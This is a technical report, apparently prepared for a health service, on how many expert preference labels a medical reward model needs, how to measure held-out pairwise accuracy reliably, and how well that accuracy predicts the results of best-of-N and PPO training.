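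In GEM, Zhao and colleagues trained on different numbers of preference pairs, and accuracy rose from 63.0% with 500 pairs to 75.7% with 3,000, or almost 5 points per doubling. But they trained and tested on general data, so these results don't directly show how much data a specialised domain needs. The learning curves in *ResponseRank* mix experts' labels with crowdworkers', so they don't show the effect of adding expert labels alone.

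*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao et al., 2025) used a small set of expert labels. Six experts helped to rate 500 multiple-choice questions about cancer care on five clinical criteria, and a reward model trained on those ratings then scored another 15,500 questions. The project used these scores and language models' ratings of the writing to choose which 7,747 questions to keep. The experts gave scores instead of comparing pairs, and dropping weak questions takes less precision than choosing between two good answers. The project also used only one dataset size, so its results can't show whether 200 rated questions would have worked or whether 2,000 would have been much better.

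A published dataset size shows what was enough for one result, and it may be far more than was necessary. In the counselling data, all 34,329 pairs gave 97.8% accuracy, 10,000 gave 96.3%, and 5,000 mixed with general data gave 95.8%. The full set used almost seven times as many domain pairs as the mixture for 2 more percentage points. A published size can also be too small for another project. PsyCoPref contains only pairs with wide gaps, so a service that needs to separate two fairly good drafts may need many more pairs.

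The health service could run the missing experiment as part of its pilot. It could have a prompted language model label the same 2,000 pairs as the physicians, using their written criteria. It would then train a second series of reward models on those labels and test both series on a separate set of physicians' labels. If the two curves stay close, the service can use the language model for its next labels. If the second curve levels off lower, the language model is probably missing part of the physicians' standard, and more of its labels are unlikely to fix that.

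## How many held-out pairs does a trustworthy accuracy figure need?

A few hundred held-out pairs can show that a reward model is much better than guessing, but telling two good reward models apart can take thousands. Labelling test pairs takes time from the same physicians who label the training pairs, so the health service should budget for the test set separately and set its size before labelling starts.

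### Sampling error

Suppose a reward model is right on a share p of all the pairs it could face. On n independent test pairs, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. At 75% accuracy with 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the 95% interval extends 6 points either way. With 1,000 pairs it extends 2.7 points.

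This formula is less reliable for small groups of pairs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every pair right, because the interval then has zero width. The Wilson interval, which the paper recommends, has a lower end of n/(n + 3.84) for a perfect score on n pairs. For 20 pairs with a dangerous draft, that is 84%, so the model could still be missing about one dangerous draft in six.

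Accuracy can also differ between small groups by chance. Ding and colleagues divided their medical image cases into 13 organ groups of 73 to 80 cases each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the better open models, scored between 56% and 72% depending on the organ. If its true accuracy were 65% for every organ, chance would typically produce a gap of about 18 points between the highest and lowest scores.

### Telling two models apart

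Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and another 73%. By the usual 5% standard, a measured difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. The number of pairs needed is therefore

n = 2.8² × V / (difference)²,

where V is the variance that one pair contributes to the difference.

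If each model has its own test set, V is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.407, and each set needs about 3,500 pairs. If both models judge the same pairs, each pair contributes +1 when only the better model is right, −1 when only the worse one is, and 0 otherwise. If only one model is right on a fifth of the pairs, V is about 0.2, and 1,700 shared pairs are enough. Sharing helps because an unusually hard batch of pairs lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference.

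*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of this formula. In its example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The example is for graded scores, which vary less than right-or-wrong verdicts, so 969 is too low for pairwise accuracy.

The table gives the figures for a shared test set, again with a fifth of pairs separating the models.

| Test pairs | 95% interval at 75% accuracy | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power | Cost at $2 to $18 per label |
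|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.0 points | 8.7 points | $400–$3,600 |
| 500 | ±3.8 points | 5.6 points | $1,000–$9,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points | 3.9 points | $2,000–$18,000 |
| 2,000 | ±1.9 points | 2.8 points | $4,000–$36,000 |
| 5,000 | ±1.2 points | 1.8 points | $10,000–$90,000 |

The service can compare two models with far fewer labels. One model is right and the other wrong on a pair exactly when they choose different drafts, and finding those pairs takes no labels. The service could run both models on 1,700 unlabelled pairs and send physicians only the 350 or so on which the models disagree. This gives the difference between the two accuracies but not either accuracy itself, and comparing a third model would require some new labels.

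The same method works for learning curves, where doubling the training data may raise accuracy by only one percentage point. If the models before and after the doubling choose differently on a tenth of pairs, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 7,800 test pairs. Only the 780 or so pairs on which the models differ need labels.

### Many pairs from few prompts or few experts

These calculations assume independent pairs. If a reward model misunderstands how warfarin works, it may get every pair about warfarin wrong, so five pairs from one question tell us less than five pairs from five questions. With m pairs in each group and a correlation ρ between the model's results within a group, n pairs are worth about

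n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, then 1,000 pairs from 200 questions are worth about 455.

DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used 1,220 preference pairs built from only 100 legal questions. It reports one model's accuracy as 81.1%, with an interval of 76.1% to 85.2%, calculated as if 280 pairs from 20 questions were independent. If ρ, the correlation between results on pairs from the same question, were 0.2, the interval would extend nearly 9 points either way instead of 4.6. The paper's main result, a gain of about 20 points or more from better training data, would probably still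 hold with that much uncertainty, but many smaller differences would not.

Pairs labelled by the same expert also form a group, because each expert has habits that a model may or may not share. Suppose five physicians label 200 test pairs each and ρ is only 0.02. The 1,000 pairs are then worth about 200 independent ones. If 50 physicians label 20 pairs each, the same total is worth about 725. A project with few experts may therefore gain more from recruiting another labeller than from asking the same ones for more labels.

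Miller's formula for clustered standard errors estimates the correlation from the data. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) instead resample whole prompts in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a mixed-effects model with a separate term for each group, which can also compare more than two language models. This method assumes that variation between groups is the same throughout the data, so comparing its result with Miller's is a useful check. None of these corrections is reliable with few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered intervals were too narrow on small tests, and suggest a Bayesian model instead.

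### Keeping test data out of training

Leakage occurs when the training data contains information about the test answers. Suppose a physician ranks drafts A, B and C in that order. If the pairs A–B and B–C go into training and A–C into the test set, the reward model can get A–C right without learning anything that applies to another question. Leakage makes the score too high, and a larger test set doesn't correct that error.

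Splitting the data by prompt, as for a learning curve, avoids this problem. Khorasani and colleagues used a hash function to turn the text of each whole conversation into a fixed number, which determined whether the conversation went into the training, development or test set. Pairs collected later for the same conversation therefore go into the same set. But a single extra space changes the hash, so the service should first group paraphrases and repeated questions from the same patient. It should also reserve some physicians' labels for the test set, or it won't know whether the model has learned a medical standard or the habits of a few labellers.

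Reusing a test set to choose the best of several models also inflates the winner's score. Suppose the service compares 20 equally good models on the same 500 pairs, and any two of them choose differently on a fifth of the pairs. The winner will score about 2.6 points above the average by luck alone. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for the number of comparisons. The service can also choose its model on a development set and run only that model on the final test set.

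### The ceiling set by wrong labels

Wrong test labels cap measured accuracy, which is one reason a learning curve can flatten. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 80%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, with 72% from pairs where the model and the label are both right and 2% from pairs where both are wrong. A team that knows the error rate can recover the true accuracy, in this case by subtracting 0.2 from the measured accuracy and dividing by 0.6. The division also widens the interval, which with 1,000 pairs grows from 2.7 points either way for measured accuracy to 4.5 for true accuracy. Detecting a true 3-point difference between models takes about 4,800 shared pairs instead of 1,700, because the measured difference is only 1.8 points.

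The error rate has to be measured on the project's own labels, because noise varies widely across public preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that it ranges from minor to nearly 50%. At the upper end, every model would score close to 50%.

The physicians' error rate of 18% came from how often they agreed with each other. On the same assumption, that errors are independent and equally common, if two experts agree on a share a of pairs, a perfect model's score against one expert's labels is

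(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The table applies this to agreement among the physicians and therapists already described, and to *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), in which two evaluators compared answers about check-up results.

| Who judged the pairs | Agreement | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
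| Physicians, answers to health questions | 70% | 82% | 76% |
| US physicians, point-of-care questions | 74–77% | 85–87% | 78–79% |
| Therapists, counselling replies with a wide gap | 87% | 93% | 84% |
| Evaluators without clinical training, check-up answers | 92% | 96% | 87% |

The last row needs caution because two people can agree and both be wrong, for example when they both like the clearer answer and miss the same medical error. These shared errors break the independence assumption. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, offer a bound that tolerates them. It assumes only that an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right. Two annotators then agree at least as often as the square of their average accuracy, so average accuracy is at most √a. For the physicians who agreed 70% of the time, that limit is 84%. Their true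 accuracy could be much lower, and a reward model that learned their shared mistakes could score above the ceiling in the table.

Agreement also depends on the question. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether single answers were correct, and pairs of physicians agreed 80% to 89% of the time on average. Those figures are higher than 70%, but physicians judged fewer than 17% of answers correct for two of the five models tested, and raters who usually said "wrong" would often agree by chance. For clinical decisions that depend on values, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that agreement between two physicians ranged from 38% to 82%. Each pair had only 50 cases in common, so much of that spread could be due to chance.

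### How a model can beat human agreement

Two physicians who each err on 18% of pairs agree only 70% of the time, because either one's mistake can cause a disagreement. A reward model that errs on 5% would match one physician's labels 79% of the time. If errors are independent, a score above 70% against a single physician means the model is more accurate than the average physician.

The comparison is misleading when the test label is a panel's majority vote, which contains fewer mistakes than one physician's label. The same physicians can look quite different depending on the baseline:

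| What a physician is compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One colleague | 70% |
| The majority of three other physicians | 76% |
| The majority of a panel of three that includes the physician | 85% |

A reward model that matches the panel 76% of the time is only as good as an ordinary physician, even though 76% is more than 70%. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which had experts and language models rate emotional-support replies, makes the same point about its own results. On the hardest quality to judge, the two experts' agreement was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models' agreement with the experts' average was at least 0.63, but this doesn't show that they were better judges. The fair baseline is one physician's agreement with the rest of the panel.

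A single average also hides where a model falls short of the experts. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that an expert's expected accuracy on an item equals the share of experts who back the majority label. They checked this on chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% when they split three to two. Experts were not far above chance on the split cases, so a weak model could look as good as they did. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. To do that, the service would need to buy several labels per item for at least part of the test set.

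### Ties, dropped pairs and easy pairs

How a team scores ties can change the same model's accuracy figure by several points. Suppose physicians call 100 of 1,000 test pairs equally good, and the reward model is right on 720 of the other 900. Its accuracy is 80% if the team drops the ties, 77% if each tie earns half a point, and 72% if ties count as mistakes. Khorasani and colleagues found that ties made up 22% of the training records in HelpSteer2 and 6% in HelpSteer3.

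Dropping ambiguous pairs has a similar effect. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. If a model scored 55% on these pairs and 88% on the rest, dropping the disputed pairs would raise its overall accuracy from 75% to 88%. The effect is small when disputes are rare. In the check-up study, one system won 69.1% of the 110 comparisons on which the evaluators agreed, and would have won 67.5% with all 120 included.

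Filtering labels can also create agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five annotations per response and kept the three that agreed most. If five annotators were choosing between two drafts, at least three of their labels would have to match, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even if they all chose at random. HelpSteer2 used graded scores, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

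*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) applied the same rule to preferences on a scale from −3 to 3, and also dropped pairs whose three remaining scores differed by more than 2. Khorasani and colleagues later tested how often a third annotator agreed with two who agreed with each other. When the two annotators' preferences had an average strength of 2 or more, the third agreed in all 3,929 cases. The filter guarantees this result, because at least one of the two gave a score of 2 or more. Even a dissenting score of −1 would have differed from that score by at least 3, and the pair would have been dropped.

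Easy pairs have the largest effect. Suppose a reward model's error in estimating margins has a standard deviation of 1, and physicians' labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The same reward model then gets very different scores:

| True margin of the test pairs | Model picks the better draft | Label picks the better draft | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% | 66% |
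| 2 | 98% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |

This helps to explain the 97.8% accuracy on counselling replies. Zhang and colleagues held out 3,291 messages, paired only the highest-scoring reply to each with the lowest-scoring one, and applied the same minimum score gap as in training. That left 2,324 pairs and excluded 29% of the messages. A model that chooses among several good drafts has to compare replies that are much closer in quality. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, kept only questions that at most two of five small models could answer, which probably made their test harder than ordinary use.

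A trivial rule can also score above chance when the mix of pairs is uneven. In 159 of Franzone and colleagues' 280 evaluation pairs, the better response answered the question and the worse one declined to, while in 83 pairs the reverse was true. A rule that always prefers an attempted answer, and guesses on the remaining 38 pairs, would score about 64%. The two models trained only on the original legal pairs scored 63.6% and 61.9%.

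The health service should draw its main test set at random from new questions and the drafts the reward model will have to choose between, including those close in quality. It can put extra pairs with dangerous drafts in a separate set so they don't distort the average. It should also report the share of ties and the score of a simple rule such as "choose the longer draft".

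## Does held-out pairwise accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Accuracy on held-out pairs predicts best-of-N results fairly well if the pairs resemble the drafts the reward model will choose between. It predicts PPO results much less reliably, so a team planning to use PPO needs other checks before deciding it has enough data.

### From accuracy to best-of-N gain

Suppose that the quality of the policy's drafts for a question follows a normal curve, and that the reward model's score is a draft's true quality plus independent normal noise. Write ρ for the correlation between score and quality. If each test pair consists of two random drafts for the same question, then

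accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The quality gap and the score gap between two drafts also have a correlation of ρ, and the formula gives the chance that the two gaps have the same sign. Scores that are pure noise have a ρ of 0 and an accuracy of 50%.

Under the same assumptions, a draft whose score is one standard deviation above average has an expected quality ρ standard deviations above average, so choosing the best of N drafts by score achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from choosing by quality. With 16 drafts, choosing by quality gives an average gain of 1.77 standard deviations over a typical draft.

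| Accuracy | ρ | Gain, best of 4 | Gain, best of 16 | Chance that the best-of-16 pick beats a new random draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 92% |
| 100% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 94% |

Early improvements in accuracy increase the best-of-16 gain the most. Going from 65% to 75% adds 0.45 standard deviations, while going from 90% to 100% adds only 0.09. If the assumptions hold, a project that will only use best-of-N can stop collecting data well before its reward model is nearly perfect.

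In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) start from the same assumptions and write accuracy as an integral, which they solve numerically. The integral has an exact solution, the arcsine formula. For example, when the noise has the same variance as the quality, the numerical solution and the formula both give 75%. Wen and colleagues also calculate what fraction of a rise in the reward model's score is real. Under these assumptions it is ρ², so at 75% accuracy half of the rise is real.

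The accuracy in the formula is agreement with true quality, so a team has to correct its measured accuracy for label noise before using the formula. With the physicians' error rate of 18%, a measured accuracy of 66% corresponds to a true accuracy of 75%.

The test pairs must also be random drafts from the policy. A reward model that gets 65% of random pairs right would get 86% right if the two drafts were always three standard deviations apart in quality. Using 86% in the formula would give a predicted best-of-16 gain of 1.60, twice the real gain. A test set of pairs with wide quality gaps, like the one for counselling replies, could lead a team to make this kind of overestimate.

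### Errors that selection can find

Independent noise is a favourable assumption because it means that adding more drafts never lowers the expected quality. A real reward model tends to overrate particular kinds of draft, and best-of-N selects those drafts.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, drop the assumption of normal noise. They write ε for the pairwise error, the chance that the reward model misorders two random drafts, and judge a policy by its win rate against random drafts. They prove that the win rate of best-of-N falls short of any other policy's by at most a constant times

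N × ε × log(1/ε) + (a penalty for good responses that N drafts are too few to find).

The first term grows with N because best-of-N can make a draft, including one that the reward model overrates, up to N times as likely. The penalty shrinks as N grows, so some intermediate N gives the best guarantee. In the worst case, no other way of choosing among sampled drafts can do much better.

This guarantee is too weak to be useful at realistic accuracies. At 75% accuracy and N = 16, the first term is about 5.5, but a win rate can't exceed 1. The normal-noise formula describes a favourable case and the bound describes the worst case. Accuracy alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

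Sriraman and Block also propose a safer variant, which picks a draft at random from the top-scoring 1/M. With 1,000 drafts and M = 16, the health service would send one of the top 63. The risk from overrated drafts then depends on M and no longer grows with the number of drafts.

They point out that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward, even when the win rate is high. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, and the reward model scores those drafts above all others but orders every other pair correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-16 would pick a dangerous draft for 1.6% of questions, and best-of-1,000 would pick one for 63%. If a dangerous draft is 100 standard deviations worse than an average one, that 1.6% cancels about nine tenths of the best-of-16 gain, although the win rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points. A test set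 of 1,000 random pairs would contain only about two pairs with a dangerous draft.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues directly tested the link between accuracy and policy quality. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it. They optimised Llama 3 8B against every model, using best-of-1,280 and PPO with no divergence penalty, and measured how much of the achievable rise in gold reward each imperfect model produced.

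The rankings of the reward models by accuracy and by results had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. As N grew, the gold reward hardly fell in some cases but dropped noticeably in others. Random label flips are probably the simplest kind of error to predict from, so a real project may see lower correlations.

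Wen and colleagues also trained ten reward models on growing portions of one dataset, from a tenth of it to all of it. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results significantly less well for these models than for models of different sizes trained on the same data. The researchers suggest that the ten models may have been too similar. A team deciding whether to buy more comparisons is also choosing between similar models, so a gain of a point or two in accuracy is weak evidence that the policy will improve.

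The correlation for PPO rose from 0.48 without a divergence penalty to 0.67 with a moderate one. Some of this rise may be chance, because the correlation without a penalty was 0.61 in the main experiment.

Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two, and comparing all ten pairs, raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The best alternative ranking measures reached 0.68 for best-of-N and 0.69 for PPO. When the team fixed the number of noisy comparisons, extra responses helped best-of-N a little but gave PPO no significant advantage. The health service therefore has little reason to pay for full rankings in its test set.

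Calibration, or how closely a reward model's predicted probabilities match the actual results, barely predicted policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

### A plateau in PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger sample of reward models. For each item in this general benchmark, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four. The team also had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses that Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, wrote to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests.

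This correlation is high partly because the 113 models varied widely in quality. If the results scatter around the trend line by the same amount everywhere, the correlation among models with a quarter of that spread in benchmark scores would be only about 0.40. A team comparing several versions of its own reward model would have a similarly narrow spread.

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO on the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results. Among those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, a higher score made little difference, and all of them brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version.

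This plateau could be encouraging for a small project, because it suggests PPO may not need the best possible reward model. But the nine tests measure general skills, so they would not detect some of the ways the policy could improve if the reward model had learned the health service's rules on when to involve a nurse.

Some high-scoring reward models produced policies that fell far below the plateau. One cause was a mismatch in lineage, for example when the team trained the Tulu policy with a reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct. Tulu 3 also descends from Llama 3.1, so even closely related models can be mismatched. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself. The health service could do this by starting its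 reward model from the same language model as its policy and training it on patients' questions.

Two other comparisons show that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how PPO-style training turns out. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two generative reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. Both policies earned steadily more reward, but one kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher score on the older RewardBench did not necessarily produce a better policy. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

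### Accurate scores that teach slowly

PPO depends on the size of score differences as well as their order. Suppose a reward model gives the policy's three most likely drafts scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, in the correct order. Best-of-3 would pick the right draft. PPO increases a draft's probability based on how far its score is above the policy's average, and here even the best draft is only 0.01 above it.

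A divergence penalty also limits what PPO can gain from small differences in score. If the penalty has weight λ, full training multiplies the odds of one draft against another by e^(score gap/λ). With λ = 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues used, a gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a gap of 0.2 multiplies them by 55.

Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. With other things equal, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

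(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its original value makes this minimum time ten times as long. The theorem holds however accurate the reward model is, because a team can move scores closer together without changing their order.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the gold reward and trained five weaker ones on pairs that the gold model had labelled. The share of pairs that came from the policy itself ranged from none to all across the five models, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as the gold reward did, but its scores were closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with a simpler relative of PPO. These are the figures for four of the six models.

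| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ordering, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one imperfect model even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.26. That advantage was temporary, because with longer training the gold reward levels off sooner under an imperfect model and may start to fall.

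After one pass, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over the two kinds of response. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because it depends on including the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow. They warn that the relationship varies with the set of models.

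High variance with low accuracy did not work either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but the gold reward did not. The best reward model also differed between policies, which no single accuracy figure could predict.

### Mistakes that do little harm

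Pairwise accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, but some errors hardly affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. If a bad draft's score is wrong but still below the policy's average, training will usually make the draft less likely.

Reward model errors on drafts that the policy almost never writes also have little effect at first. A dangerous mistake that appears in one of every 1,000 drafts is therefore a more immediate problem for best-of-1,000 sampling than for a short PPO run. This protection weakens as training continues, because Shang and colleagues can prove errors harmless only on drafts whose starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time.

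Some reward model errors can even help training. Suppose the policy often replies "please ask your pharmacist", which is safe but only moderately useful, and rarely writes a full and correct answer. Because the common reply scores above average and appears often, the policy can get stuck on it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored this reply low would push the policy towards the better answer sooner.

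Shang and colleagues then adjusted accuracy to reflect how harmful each mistake would be. The adjusted measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, across three families of language model. Some correlations were still weak, so the adjustment only partly fixes accuracy as a predictor of policy quality.

### The "accuracy paradox"

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, and saved versions at different stages of training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these versions to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, with PPO. On all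 three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

The main weakness is that the team judged the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) are barely higher than those of the best reward models under test. A policy could therefore score well by producing responses that the judges wrongly prefer. The team also searched over many combinations of reward model and training length for the best result, which makes it more likely that chance decided the winner. All the results come from one dataset and one reward model architecture, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

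Reward variance may explain some of the pattern. On relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate reward model. On factuality it gave less variable scores, so variance cannot be the whole explanation. These experiments show that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy, but they don't justify choosing a less accurate one or stopping data collection early.

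### Do tests matched to a domain predict better?

A general benchmark may predict policy quality poorly because it tests the wrong skills. Wen and colleagues divided their prompts into five categories and compared accuracy in each category with results in every category. For best-of-N on mathematics, results had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy in the other categories. Code results also correlated most strongly with accuracy on code pairs. With PPO, however, accuracy on mathematics pairs barely predicted mathematics results, with a correlation of 0.15. They suggest that training on one type of prompt may affect the others.

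The strongest evidence for matching the benchmark to the task comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark covers common knowledge, values, safety concerns and idioms in ten cultures. They used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with GRPO, another relative of PPO, and tested the results on multilingual cultural tasks. Scores on the cultural benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in policy performance (a correlation above 0.77), while scores on a general benchmark translated into many languages explained less than 10%. The cultural benchmark was also the better predictor in a best-of-16 test with 20 reward models.

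Part of this success may come from GPT-4o's role in both measurements, since it helped write and translate the benchmark's prompts and also graded the policies' open-ended answers. A medical project would have the same problem if it used one language model both to label its test pairs and to grade its final policy.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular user. Both answers in each pair have high general quality, but only one meets that user's stated needs. The team compared the benchmark with two earlier ones for personal preferences, using six reward models and a half-billion-parameter policy. The new benchmark's Spearman correlation with results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, while neither earlier benchmark exceeded 0.15.

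On these figures, the new benchmark predicts policy quality better than its rivals do, but still only weakly. The least accurate reward model, right on about 54% of pairs, produced the second-best policy under both methods. With PPO, it more than doubled the policy's original score. A reward model with 66% accuracy cut that score almost by half. The test pairs came from Gemini 3 Flash, a far stronger model than the policy, so accuracy on them may be a poor measure of how well the reward models judged responses in training.

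Removing that surprising reward model would raise the correlations from 0.26 to 0.70 and from 0.37 to 0.90. Ma and colleagues describe their rankings as statistically robust because they measured each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs in each domain. More pairs make each accuracy figure more precise, but the correlation is still computed from six reward models.

Matching a test to the reward model's intended use may matter as much as matching it to the subject. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used several reward models to train language models, which people then judged on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that people rated lower. The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human preferences with 2,555 prompts that have checkable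 answers. For each of those prompts, one language model wrote 32 responses, so the reward model has to find errors that occur naturally among similar responses. The benchmark can expose weaknesses that an average would hide. One 340-billion-parameter reward model was right on 70% of general-knowledge pairs but only 49% of coding pairs.

Most of these correlations are based on very few reward models. The intervals in the table are rough because they assume the models are independent, but many share training data or a base model.

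| Source | Method | Reward models | Correlation of accuracy or benchmark score with results | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-1,280 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | 0.61 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GRPO | 17 | Above 0.77 | 0.5 to 0.9 (for 0.77) |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
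| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.6 to 0.9 |
| Razin and colleagues | Relative of PPO | 6 | −0.40 | −0.9 to 0.6 |

Only the correlation from Malik and colleagues is at all precise, and it applies to general skills and best-of-N. Results based on six models are compatible with almost any relationship between accuracy and policy quality. Nobody has yet measured this relationship for PPO in a narrow domain precisely enough for a project to rely on.

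### Checks before training a policy

The health service can learn more by testing its reward model on its own policy's drafts. For each new question, it should draw two random drafts from the policy and ask a physician to compare them. The best-of-N formula assumes pairs drawn this way, so the service can use the reward model's accuracy on them to calculate an expected gain. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models that did well on other models' responses but poorly on the policy's own tended to train it poorly.

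Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in drawing test pairs from the policy. Accuracy on such pairs had a correlation of 0.64 with best-of-N results and 0.65 with PPO results, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for the benchmark's original pairs. But their reward models differed only in how many training labels had been randomly flipped, and the resulting errors may be similar on any model's responses. If the training data lacks one of the policy's habits, the reward model can make a different kind of error, which shows up only on the policy's own drafts. PPO can also create new habits, so the service should collect a second set of pairs from the trained policy.

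Physicians can also check whether choosing from more drafts keeps improving the result. Suppose the policy writes 64 drafts for each of 400 questions, and the service records the reward model's highest-scoring draft among the first 16 and among all 64. These will be the same draft for about a quarter of the questions. For the other 300 or so, physicians compare the two drafts without knowing which was chosen from 16 and which from 64. This costs $600 to $5,400.

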